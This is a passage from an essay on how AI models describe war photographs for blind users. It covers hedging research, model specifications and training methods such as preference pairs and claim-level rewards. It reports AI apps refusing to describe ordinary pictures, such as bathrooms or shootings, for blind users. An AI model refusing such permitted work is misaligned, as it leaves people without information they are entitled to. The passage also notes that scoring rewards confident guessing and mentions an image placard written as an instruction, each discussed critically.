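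The participants still believed many of the wrong captions. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton had written that some people thought "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption began "I am not really confident, but I think" and described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. Despite the hedge, one woman made sense of the caption by imagining an older man on the skateboard, which would fit a message about not being past one's best. She said she would probably have shared the tweet as a picture of a skateboarder. Readers are probably even more likely to believe a caption that says "possibly a missile" in a war photograph, because a missile fits a war better than a skateboarder fits a political message.

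Another caption described a person with a tennis racquet, again with a warning of low confidence. One participant said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a beach ball or a badminton racquet. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's statue of David. He had noticed the hedge but thought it applied only to the object, when the whole scene was wrong. He also called the confidence levels the least useful information he had received.

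MacLeod and colleagues then tested different caption phrasings online with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some read captions that stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others read captions that stressed the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Both kinds also had versions that used words instead of numbers. Stressing the chance of error lowered trust in captions that didn't seem to fit their tweets from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. Numbers and words worked about equally well, and the phrasing didn't affect how much people trusted the captioning system overall.

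The researchers recommended stressing the possibility of error. That is reasonable advice for odd captions, but it may not help much with war photographs. When a caption fitted its tweet, the phrasing made no difference to trust, and people who read about the chance of error found the caption slightly more helpful. One of these captions described a bear swimming in a picture of two otters, which fitted a tweet about wildlife photographs. Similarly, "a missile strike" would fit a post about a missile attack even if the picture showed an old gas explosion. Readers who judge a caption by how well it fits the post will be least suspicious of errors that support the post's story.

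Showing readers where models disagree works better. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to find unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult pictures, such as charts, a medicine bottle and a trading card. For each picture, participants received either one description, a list of nine (three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), or a summary of where those nine agreed and disagreed.

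| What participants received | Unreliable claims found per picture | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| A list of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| A summary of agreements and disagreements | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Most of the added suspicion was justified. Of the 118 claims that people flagged when using the summaries, 91 were incorrect or speculative and 13 were false alarms. In one false alarm, a participant doubted that a map showed Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it. Most of the rest were matters of opinion.

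The study also shows how readers judge a single description. One participant considered a chart description very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although it had some of the worst factual errors in the study. Another wondered why a description said that something "appears to be" a baseball card and then named the team. People seem to treat a confident tone as evidence of accuracy, so they may doubt a model's sound claims if it hedges obvious facts and believe its guesses if it states them boldly. Participants most often flagged single descriptions for lacking detail, which is another reason to describe the visible parts of a war photograph fully when leaving out the cause.

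Disagreement between models can reveal only errors that they don't share. If all three models labeled the shape under the blanket a body, a summary would list the body as an agreed fact. A summary such as "two models mention a missile strike and one a gas explosion" can also give readers two unsupported causes. When models disagree about blame or death, a developer could write "heavy damage" without mentioning the disagreement, and offer the individual descriptions to users who ask for them.

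Frequent users of these tools may already be sceptical. For *Everyday Uncertainty* (2025), Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues interviewed 20 blind users of generative AI between April and September 2024. These users treated all information as tentative, including what sighted people told them. One was about to microwave a packet of macaroni cheese when he realised that an app had misidentified it as a hot pie. Another relied on AI only for tasks where he already had some idea of the answer.

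These strategies depend on the reader being able to check the description. A person can feel a packet or ask a friend about a room, but can't touch a courtyard in another country and may not know what to expect there. Even a sceptical reader therefore needs the description to identify what is uncertain. The interviews also can't be compared directly with the 2017 study, because the tools had changed and Tang and colleagues recruited only people who already used generative AI.

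The 26 blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) disagreed about whether they wanted confidence ratings. Some thought a rating would save time by showing them when to ask someone else. One objected that an AI has nothing to measure its own accuracy against, and another didn't want the extra information at all. A participant who wanted verbal labels such as "less certain" stressed that they should show which part of a document is in doubt. This approach also suits war photographs. "I'm less sure about the badge on his sleeve, which is blurred" shows the reader which detail to ask about, unlike "75% confident" applied to a whole description.

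### Why standing disclaimers don't help

Many services attach the same notice to every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes". Readers learn nothing from it about the description in front of them. By Bayes' rule, a notice should raise a reader's estimate of the odds of an error only if it appears more often with wrong descriptions than with right ones, and this one appears with all of them. Even the weak hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* were more informative. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.2.

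A general notice can still be useful to someone who has never used such a system, and the best place for it is the introduction to the service. Repeating it after every description makes screen reader users listen to the same words each time, and may lead developers to think they have dealt with the problem when they haven't. A statement such as "The image does not show what damaged the building" is more useful because it applies to the specific picture and corrects an assumption that readers would probably make.

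### Refusing to describe

A model can also be too cautious and refuse to describe a picture at all. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed had been refused when they asked about photographs of a shooting, male body parts or scenes such as bathrooms. One woman said she wasn't sure she wanted to see such material, but "everybody else in my world can see it". Another participant's app refused to describe a bathroom until he explained he was worried about bumps on the floor.

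Refusing to describe a photograph of a shooting doesn't prevent unwarranted inferences. The user still knows the picture exists and may rely on the post beside it to learn what the picture shows.

Graphic material needs care because a user may come across it by accident. The model can give a plain outline first and let the user choose whether to hear more: "The image shows a dead man with severe head injuries, lying in a street. I can describe the injuries if you want." This treats blind users more like sighted ones, who can look away.

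### Does caution help people who deny atrocities?

A serious objection to this restraint is that it helps people who deny documented atrocities. They can quote "the image does not show who killed them" as if an AI system had judged the evidence insufficient. Words such as "alleged" and "unverified" can make a settled question look open for years, and a model that adds them to millions of descriptions could do this on a scale no newspaper could match.

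Hedging is inaccurate when good evidence exists. Someone who reads that an event "possibly" happened will usually infer that the writer lacks strong evidence, which is false if investigators have established that it happened. Suppose a reliable archive identifies a photograph as one of those from Abu Ghraib. Writing "The image may show a prisoner being mistreated" would mislead readers about what is known. The model should write that US soldiers abused prisoners there and name an investigation that established it.

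The objection is weaker when the only evidence is an uncaptioned photograph. A confident guess would sometimes be wrong, and anyone who wanted to dismiss the rest could use the mistake to do so. When *The New York Times* left out one fact about a malnourished boy's health, critics used the omission to reject the picture as evidence of hunger in Gaza. Similarly, if a model invented an air strike when describing a picture of a real massacre, deniers could point to the error.

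A description can satisfy both concerns if it separates what the picture shows from what is known about the event and puts established findings first. A reply that begins "The photograph does not show who fired" and mentions the investigation three sentences later is easy to quote selectively. This version is much harder to misuse: "Investigators found that soldiers killed the people in this photograph. They relied on witnesses and radio recordings, because the picture itself does not show the shooting."

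A government's denial doesn't weaken strong evidence against it. The model should report the denial and attribute it, but should not go back to calling a finding "unclear" if independent investigators have supported it. It should also require equally strong evidence before dropping its hedges, whichever side is accused of the killing.

Many claims have been partly checked, which makes them neither established facts nor unsupported guesses. In Nieman Reports' *Truth in the Age of Social Media*, Mark Little, founder of Storyful, a news agency that checks material from social media, argued that journalists should not broadcast a video and simply add that nobody can verify it: "You must tell us what you did to verify it". He said they should also provide whatever context exists. "Unverified" could mean that a team spent a week checking a video or that nobody checked it, and people who want to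 dismiss the video can use the word in either case.

Storyful also avoids giving a single verdict on a whole video. According to the Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, it checks the source, date and location separately and labels each as confirmed, corroborated or unconfirmed. An AI system with a search tool can do the same, provided that it reports only checks it has carried out. If a user asks about a post that claims to show a warehouse burning in Odesa on May 3, the answer might be:

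> The cranes and church behind the fire match published photographs of Odesa's port, which corroborates the location. The date is unconfirmed. I found no copy from before May 3, but the picture could be older. The source is also unconfirmed, because I found only the account that posted the picture and nothing to show who took it.

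## Writing the behaviour into a specification

A model may describe millions of pictures, so its developer can't decide for each one whether to mention a rifle or point out that the cause of the damage isn't visible. The developer has to settle such questions in advance in a behaviour specification, a written statement of how the model should act. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish one. Both documents restrict the use of true statements to mislead people, though neither is about war photographs.

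### What Anthropic and OpenAI already require

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. The constitution's standard of honesty covers false statements and also false impressions that Claude intentionally creates through technically true statements, framing or selective emphasis. A model that met this standard would not write the vivid description of the courtyard to make readers believe an air strike had happened.

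A model could write a misleading description by accident. If it has learned from captions that air strikes and collapsed flats go together, it may mention an air strike when a photograph shows only collapsed flats. A ban on intentional deception doesn't cover this, so a developer also needs a rule that the model take reasonable care over what readers will conclude.

Under the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which OpenAI has since revised, the model should by default not mislead users or third parties, either by making untrue statements or by deliberately leaving out facts that would significantly alter what the user believes. The rifle in the courtyard is such a fact. A separate rule against steering users towards an agenda lists selective emphasis as one way of doing so. But the word "deliberately" leaves the same gap as "intentionally" does in Anthropic's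 document.

The Model Spec also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. "Possibly a missile strike" ranks above no answer if it is right and below it if it is wrong, so a model can't use the ranking alone to decide whether to write it. The decision also depends on how much worse a wrong guess is than no answer. OpenAI asks for more caution when mistakes could do serious harm, but leaves the exact trade-off to the model's judgement.

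Another rule requires the model to omit a detail if it is uncertain and not essential. This would remove "missile" from a description of the courtyard. But the rule might also lead a model to omit any mention of the cause, and readers would then assume an attack.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user shares a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the medicine's name. Replying "I can't answer that" breaks the rules, and so does guessing that the pill is ibuprofen. The example applies well to war photographs, except that the user can usually read the bottle, while someone who found the courtyard photograph online can't check what is under the blanket.

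Other rules in the Model Spec also settle part of a question about war photographs:

| Question | What OpenAI's rules settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| May the model describe severe injuries? | Yes, in news and historical contexts | Whether to warn the listener first |
| What if a placard in the picture reads "Describe this as a massacre"? | Text in an image is information and has no authority as an instruction | How to report the accusation |
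| Whose account should the model give when armies disagree? | It should describe significant views in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence | Whose acceptance counts, if most of a country believes its army's denial |
| May it write a one-sided text? | Generally yes, on request | Whether that includes an unsupported caption for a real photograph, which could mislead third parties |

A published rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance ranging from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking on OpenAI's public test of 596 prompts. Those prompts cover only text, and OpenAI tests behaviour with images internally, so the public scores don't show how well its models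 follow the rules when they describe a photograph.

### OpenAI's category of ungrounded inference

OpenAI once had a rule closer to the problem of war photographs. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on an early model that accepted images, defined "ungrounded inferences" as those that the user's image and text do not justify. The examples were questions about a person in a picture, such as "what job does she have?" and "who is more dangerous?"

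OpenAI made the model refuse such questions about people. It called this a conservative approach and hoped later models could answer in low-risk contexts. Its tests measured how often the model refused, which is a poor check on descriptions, because a model could refuse to answer "What is this man's job?" and still call him a soldier when asked to describe the picture.

According to the same report, more refusals would not have satisfied blind users. By September 2023, 16,000 blind and low-vision people were testing Be My AI, a description tool built on the model, and requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of people's visible characteristics, which sighted people can see for themselves. They also complained of basic errors delivered with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence", such as when the tool told one tester about an item that was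 not on the menu.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) applied the category to voices. OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions about traits that a recording cannot reveal, such as a speaker's intelligence or occupation, and to hedge its answers about traits that a recording plausibly can reveal, such as an accent ("they sound like they have a British accent"). The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. For images, OpenAI referred readers to its earlier reports and said it had found no additional risks.

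Sorting questions by what the evidence could reveal makes sense for photographs too, but a model needs to do more than refuse or hedge. If someone asks whether the man in the courtyard is a soldier, it can give the relevant evidence without guessing by answering, "He is holding a rifle, but the picture doesn't show whether he is a soldier."

In April 2025 OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on disallowed combinations of text and images and checked whether they refused too often, according to the models' system card. The second check matters to blind users, but neither would catch an unwarranted "soldier" in an ordinary description.

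### A principle, a list or worked cases

A developer could write a general principle of honesty, a detailed list of rules, or a principle with worked cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes "be honest" as a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", so OpenAI adds hard rules, defaults that users can change, lists of considerations for grey areas, and short examples of good and bad answers.

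The differences appear with pictures that nobody planned for. For example, a user might upload a still from a drone's thermal camera. It shows three pale figures lying beside a truck, and someone has added the words "enemy squad eliminated".

A model given the principle "do not create false impressions" can still write "three dead soldiers" in good faith if it takes the figures in this picture for dead soldiers. Reviewers could disagree about whether the model had broken the principle, and its wording would give them little help in deciding.

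A detailed list of rules would produce more consistent descriptions of rifles, uniforms and blankets, and reviewers could check them quickly. But the list might have no rule for thermal images. If it required the model to quote all legible text but had no rule on attribution, the model might repeat "enemy squad eliminated" as a fact about the scene. Rules can also fail in situations they were meant for. "Always say that the image does not show what caused the damage" produces a false statement when the picture shows a missile going through a wall. Each added exception makes the list longer and contradictions more likely.

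Worked cases give the model something to reason from. The case of the blanket suggests writing "figures" instead of "dead soldiers", and a case about a social media post suggests attributing the added words:

> Three figures lie beside a truck in what looks like a thermal image. Someone has added the words "enemy squad eliminated". The image does not show who the figures are or whether they are alive.

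This approach fails when a model copies the wording of a case without learning the reason for it. For example, it might write "The image does not show what is under the blanket" about a photograph of a family picnic. The choice of cases can also introduce bias. If every case casts suspicion on the same army, the model may learn to describe that army with suspicion.

A principle with worked cases is still the best basis, along with a few fixed rules for things the system must never do, such as invent a source. The drone picture illustrates the reasons for this choice but doesn't prove it right, so a developer should try all three forms on the same unfamiliar pictures. A useful standard from OpenAI is that the text should let one reader write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking the rules.

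More capable models will need fewer rules about some things, and may recognise a thermal image or a mortar round without any guidance. But OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values. A model won't learn from better image recognition how much worse it is to blame the wrong army than to leave a reader without an answer.

### A draft specification

These ten clauses are an original proposal, not any developer's policy. Several are adapted from news agencies' caption rules. "Operator" means a business or organisation that builds a product on the model.

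1. Describe the picture so that someone who cannot see it forms only beliefs that the image or a reliable source supports. Judge the description by what readers will probably conclude, whatever the model meant.
2. By default, describe the visible people, actions, objects and damage in plain words. Include any visible detail that could change what readers think happened, such as a rifle or tied hands.
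3. Do not state a cause, culprit, motive, relationship, legal status or death unless the image or a reliable source establishes it. Choose a broader term over a hedged guess, except when warning someone of danger.
4. Name the source of any disputable claim that comes from outside the image, and put the source before the claim. This applies to captions, posts, words added to the picture and the user's own account.
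5. If reliable investigators have established what happened, and good evidence links the picture to that event, give their finding first and do not hedge it.
6. State what the image does not show when readers would otherwise assume an answer that matters. Do not hint at an answer or attach a general warning about AI.
7. Let operators change the length, format, vocabulary and amount of graphic detail. Do not let them present an unsupported claim about a real picture as fact.
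8. When a user asks for a best guess, give one if the evidence favours it. Keep it separate from the description, explain what it is based on and mention the main alternative. Do not guess a stranger's identity or who committed a crime.
9. Write fiction, opinion and one-sided arguments on request, but do not caption a real photograph with an unsupported accusation.
10. When completeness and caution conflict, follow this order:
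    - protect the user and the people pictured from serious danger;
    - leave out unsupported claims about death, blame and identity;
    - keep visible details that could change readers' conclusions, even distressing ones;
    - state the important unknowns;
    - add other details if there is room.

The order in the last clause prevents a model from omitting the rifle to be cautious. Some readers may wrongly conclude that the man holding it shot someone, but the rifle is visible, and omitting it would mislead them in another way. If alt text has room for only one more fact, the rifle also comes before the statement that the cause of the damage isn't visible, because readers can ask about the damage but wouldn't know to ask about the rifle. The model does leave out the name on a prisoner's uniform, even though it is visible, because publishing it could endanger him or his family.

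Operators need different settings because their readers do different things with a description:

| Operator | Suitable settings | Output for the courtyard photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | A draft caption, with separate fields for place, date and source that accept "unknown" | "Place: unknown. Date: unknown. Source: none supplied." |
| Accessibility tool | A short description first and more on request; graphic detail if the listener has chosen it | "A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket. A man with a rifle stands behind him." |
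| Evidence archive | Tentative search tags, stored apart from the description; identifying details only under controlled access | "Tags: rifle, damaged housing, possible casualty." |

The tag "possible casualty" would be a poor choice of words in a public description, but in an archive it helps investigators find the picture and look at it themselves. The archive has to keep its tags off public pages, where readers could take them for findings.

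A newsroom may want the model to call members of a particular group "terrorists". The draft allows this for people whom a reliable source identifies as members, but the model still describes an unidentified man on a roof as "a man with a rifle".

The draft gives operators less freedom than OpenAI does. In the Model Spec, not misleading people is a default that an operator can override with explicit instructions, although OpenAI's usage policies may prohibit the result. The stricter rule could block legitimate work, such as a film studio's invented captions for realistic pictures, so the draft allows these as fiction when the audience will know they are invented. A propagandist could pretend to be a film studio, and the model may have no way of telling. No wording of the specification can prevent that, so the AI developer also needs to monitor how operators use the model.

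### Three hard requests

Suppose a user uploads the courtyard photograph and asks, "Who did this?" The question assumes that somebody did. If the model has a search tool, it should look for the picture's origin before answering. If it finds nothing, it could reply:

> The image doesn't show who was responsible, or whether anyone attacked the building. The upper floors of a block of flats have collapsed, and there is smoke. A man with a rifle stands behind a man kneeling beside a shape under a blanket, but nothing in the image links him to the damage. I searched for other copies of the image and found none. Where did you find the picture?

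If the search finds accusations, the model should report them with their sources. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another. Stating an unconfirmed reason as fact and dismissing the question as "all just speculation" are both violations. A good answer gives the reported reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them.

The user may insist on a best guess. The evidence favours a broad answer about the cause and none about the culprit:

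> My best guess is that an explosion damaged the building, because the upper floors have collapsed and there is smoke. A fire is the main alternative. I can't tell whether an explosion would have come from a weapon or a gas leak, and I have no basis for guessing who was responsible.

Some users will find this evasive, particularly if they know that only one side in the war has aircraft. But that fact helps identify who was responsible only if the place, the date and an air strike are already established. If a reliable caption gives the place and date, the model can explain, as background, which forces were active there at the time.

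The request "Write a caption blaming the army" sets two of OpenAI's rules against each other. The model should generally help users argue for one side, and it should not mislead third parties. One of OpenAI's examples of permitted advocacy is an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys. Readers of that argument can recognise it as an opinion. A caption works differently, because readers take it as information about what the photograph shows. The draft therefore lets the model write an essay criticising the army's conduct, but not caption this photograph with an accusation that nothing supports:

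> I can't say that the army did this, because neither the picture nor your message shows what damaged the building. You could use this caption: "A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket near a block of flats with collapsed upper floors. Another man stands behind him with a rifle." If you send me a statement from a witness or an investigation that blames the army, I'll add it.

The model should refuse even if the user says that the caption is their own speech and that they are responsible for it. They can still write it themselves, so the refusal does them little harm, whereas a false caption could mislead everyone who sees the post. The model should help if the user has evidence. If someone writes "I live here and saw the army shell the building", the model can attribute the claim to a witness: "The army shelled this block of flats, according to a resident who saw the attack." If an inquiry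 has established that the army was responsible, the model should state this plainly in the caption and name the inquiry.

The last request, "Describe this for my blind father, don't hold back," asks for more visible detail. The model should provide it without adding guesses, which the father couldn't check. It should still call the shape under the blanket a shape. If he asks whether it is a body, the model can give a best guess based on its size and outline.

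If a photograph shows severe injuries, "don't hold back" is a good reason for the model to describe them without first asking permission. But the father did not make the request, and he may be listening as a screen reader reads the answer aloud, so the model should still open with a one-line warning that gives him a chance to stop.

"Don't hold back" may also be a request for livelier writing. The model can describe the colours, the light and where each person is in the frame, but "Grief hangs over the courtyard" would still be a guess about what the kneeling man feels.

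## Training a model to describe this way

A good specification in a model's instructions may not be enough, because the model has learned from millions of captions that "air strike" often goes with collapsed flats. Developers can change those captions, add better examples or alter what training rewards. Each method corrects a different cause of unwarranted inferences.

### Captions that contain more than the picture

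The workers who described the Flickr30K photographs speculated despite their instructions, and a model trained on their sentences learns to speculate too. News captions cause a different problem, because the facts they add to the picture are usually true. In NYTimes800k, a collection of captioned pictures from *The New York Times*, 97% of captions contain at least one named entity, such as a person or a place, according to *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (2023).

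Even a correct news caption can teach a model to guess, depending on what the model receives along with the picture. *MUNIChus* (Chen, Plum and colleagues, 2026) defines news captioning as combining an article with its image, so a model can learn to take a caption's "Kharkiv" from the article. If a developer trains on the same caption without the article, the model can predict "Kharkiv" only by guessing from the look of the street.

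Scoring can strengthen a model's habit of guessing at details. *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models* (2026) describes a BBC clip about an 89-year-old man, Malcolm Metcalf. One model gave his name and age and got full marks for named entities. Another wrote "two pilots in the cockpit" and got zero for recall. This scoring was reasonable for a news clip with on-screen text and a voiceover. The same measure, applied to uncaptioned war photographs, would give no credit for "a man with a rifle" and would reward a lucky guess at his unit.

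### When words outweigh the image

A model also favours words that usually go together, a tendency called a language prior. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, studied it by giving models a picture and a sentence with a gap, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The words suggest volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. The researchers measured the strength of the prior by showing the model only the text:

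$$\text{prior} = \frac{P(\text{model's guess})}{P(\text{model's guess}) + P(\text{right word})}$$

A score of 0.99 means that the text alone makes the wrong guess 99 times as likely as the right word.

The researchers wanted to find where the image stopped influencing the answer, so before looking at the final answer they asked three kinds of question: whether the picture shows soccer, who is playing which game, and whether the women are playing volleyball. They then compared cases in which the image corrected the model's text-only guess with cases in which the model kept that guess. Averaged over four models, accuracy was lower when the model kept its guess, by 9.8 percentage points on finding the soccer game, 10.7 on who was playing what, and 33.7 on rejecting the false alternative. When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong guess, it had recognised the right thing in the picture 92.9% of the time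 but rejected the false alternative only 16.1% of the time.

So the models often detected the evidence but still gave answers that matched the familiar story. A model might similarly answer that no missile is visible in the courtyard, then complete "The upper floors collapsed after an" with "air strike".

A strong prior sometimes changed a model's answer even when the model had passed all the earlier questions. Across five models, final accuracy in such cases was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when the prior was at least 0.99. The differences are modest and the models small, and Fang and colleagues note that larger models can often overrule a misleading sentence. But while the beach picture contradicts "volleyball", nothing in the courtyard picture contradicts "air strike", so better vision alone would not correct that guess.

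### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 55% sure that a missile hit a building, guessing earns 0.55 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still scores higher on average when the search finds nothing.

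They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. For the model that is 55% sure of a missile:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing |
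|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.50 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

The rule works better for single questions than for descriptions, which contain many claims of unequal importance. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it treats all errors as equally serious. Even if the tests changed, a model would still be rewarded for long, confident answers if the people or models rating its answers prefer them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such preferences push a model towards detailed fabrication.

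### Cleaning or rewriting captions

Developers can first intervene when they collect images and captions. The model still learns to predict each caption, but it trains on cleaner text.

Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned web images, is a well-known example. Its creators filtered the images and text and checked that each caption overlapped with labels from an image-recognition system, according to *Conceptual 12M* (2021). They then replaced names with general terms and deleted dates. *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019) gives an example in which a caption placing Justin Timberlake at a named festival in Franklin, Tennessee, on September 23, 2017, became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city." In a sample of about 4,000 cleaned captions, 90.3% received a rating of good from at least two of three raters.

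*Informative Image Captioning with External Sources of Information* (2019) objects that replacing names causes "severe loss of information". For war photographs, the claims that remain after the names are replaced are a bigger problem. "A father mourns his son after an air strike on Kharkiv" would become "a father mourns his son after an air strike on a city", which still includes the family relationship, the death and the air strike.

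A better method is to have a model check each caption's claims against the image and rewrite the caption using only the claims the image supports. The rewriting model may make the same unwarranted inferences as the model being trained, though, and would then add them to millions of examples, so people need to check samples. The developer should also keep some original captions as input text, so that the model being trained learns to attribute facts to them.

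### Supervised examples

In supervised fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write an ideal answer for each image and request. Training makes those answers more probable by reducing this loss, where *V*, *T* and *Y* again stand for the patches, the request and the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Fine-tuning on written examples quickly teaches a model a format, such as a short description followed by the important unknowns. But the training loss gives "shape" no more weight than "the", and no example marks "body" as a mistake. The writers must also work from exactly what the model will receive. If they know from the original caption that the blanket covers a body, they may write "body", and the model will again learn to guess.

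Training a model heavily on descriptions can damage its other skills. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-VL on captions that Gemini had written for two million images. The model's average score on five tests of visual question answering fell from 66.9 to 58.2. Mixing in other tasks or using fewer examples should reduce the damage.

### Preference pairs

Preference training shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request. The most common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), minimises:

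$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(Y^{+})}{p_{\text{ref}}(Y^{+})} - \log\frac{p(Y^{-})}{p_{\text{ref}}(Y^{-})}\right]\right)$$

*Y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *Y*⁻ the rejected one, and all the probabilities depend on the image and the request. The subscript "ref" marks a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model's probability for the preferred answer rises relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy.

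A pair for the courtyard photograph needs to differ in only one unwarranted claim. The preferred answer is:

> A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket in the courtyard of a block of flats. Another man stands behind him, holding a rifle. The building's upper floors have collapsed, and there is smoke.

The rejected answer is:

> A man kneels beside a body under a blanket in the courtyard of a block of flats. Another man stands behind him, holding a rifle. The building's upper floors have collapsed, and there is smoke.

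The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The terms for "A man kneels beside a" are the same in both answers and cancel, and the terms for the matching words after "shape" and "body" should mostly cancel too. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the choice between "shape" and "body". If the developer instead paired the cautious and vivid courtyard descriptions, the model could lower the loss by changing its tone or sentence length.

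Research on preference training supports using rejected answers that are close to the preferred ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, report that trivially wrong rejected answers distort training and make a model's confidence less accurate. In medical imaging, one word can also change the meaning of a report. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) criticise existing methods there for giving critical words the same weight as filler and for teaching style over correctness. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested nine versions of the method on two medical models and found inconsistent gains over supervised fine-tuning.

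One pair also can't teach the reason for the preference. A model that saw only the pair above might learn never to write "body". The developer needs other pairs that pull in different directions:

| Input | Preferred | Rejected | What the pair discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dead man whose fatal head wound is visible above a blanket | "A dead man lies under a blanket" | "There is a shape under a blanket" | Avoiding all mention of death |
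| The courtyard | The full description | The same text without the man with the rifle | Leaving out awkward facts |
| The courtyard | "A man kneels" | "A man appears to be kneeling" | Hedging what is plainly visible |
| A missile going through a wall | "A missile is hitting the building" | "The image does not show what is damaging the building" | Disclaimers used by rote |
| The courtyard, with a post blaming an air strike | "The post says that an air strike hit the flats" | "An air strike hit the flats" | Repeating the post as fact |

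Many pairs like the last one should vary the date, event and place. *COVE* (2025) cites research on real images with false captions, which found that the date and event were each wrong in about 25% of cases and the place in about 18%.

In recent preference training, the images closest to war damage show natural disasters. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) used only 229 preference examples, each with an image and a tweet, to adjust models that rate disaster severity. The training left the visual encoder unchanged. Freezing the encoder is common and saves compute, but training then mainly affects how the model uses what the encoder detects. If the encoder can't tell a crutch from a rifle, preference pairs about wording won't correct that.

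### Rewards for single claims

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each request, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A single score for a whole description is a poor training signal because it doesn't show which sentence lost points.

*ClaimDiff-RL* scores individual claims instead. A judge model compares the new description with a reference description, lists their differences and checks each against the image. It treats the reference as a list of things to check, because the reference may be wrong too. One version of the reward is:

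$$R = 1 - \frac{E}{W_{\max}\, D}$$

*D* is the number of differences, *E* is the sum of the new description's errors weighted by severity, and *W*max is the largest weight. The researchers' default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If the judge finds four differences for the courtyard, and the draft adds an air strike (a severe error) and leaves out the smoke (a minor one), the reward is 1 − 2.6/(1.6 × 4), or about 0.59. Removing the air strike leaves three differences and one minor error, which raises the reward to about 0.79.

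The weights control a trade-off between invention and omission. The researchers tested them with a related reward, which compares the new description's errors with the reference's, on 160 images that people had described:

| Severity weights | Invented details per description | Missing facts per description |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

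Penalizing severe errors more heavily cut invented details by up to 39%, but missing facts nearly doubled. A developer training a model to describe war photographs should therefore also treat leaving out a rifle as a severe error.

However, these figures are a poor measure of unwarranted inferences, because the test counted an added claim as invented only if the image contradicted it. The courtyard photograph doesn't contradict the claim of an air strike. A judge for war photographs also needs the verdict "the image does not settle this", and must count claims that receive it as errors when they concern death, cause or blame.

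The judge also makes mistakes. Three experts checked about 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 87%. Without a human-written reference, it found 0.97 invented details per description instead of 1.52, and 0.44 missing facts instead of 0.80. The descriptions were the same, so it probably overlooked some errors.

*CCCaption* (2026) also rewards completeness and correctness separately, and warns that earlier reinforcement learning for captions produced wordy descriptions with severe fabrications. It describes a different system, CapRL, that rewards a caption for helping a language model answer questions about the picture. For war photographs, those questions would need to include ones whose right answer is "the picture doesn't show this". Otherwise, a question like "What damaged the building?" would lead the system to reward a caption that supplied a cause.

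### Rewards for honest confidence

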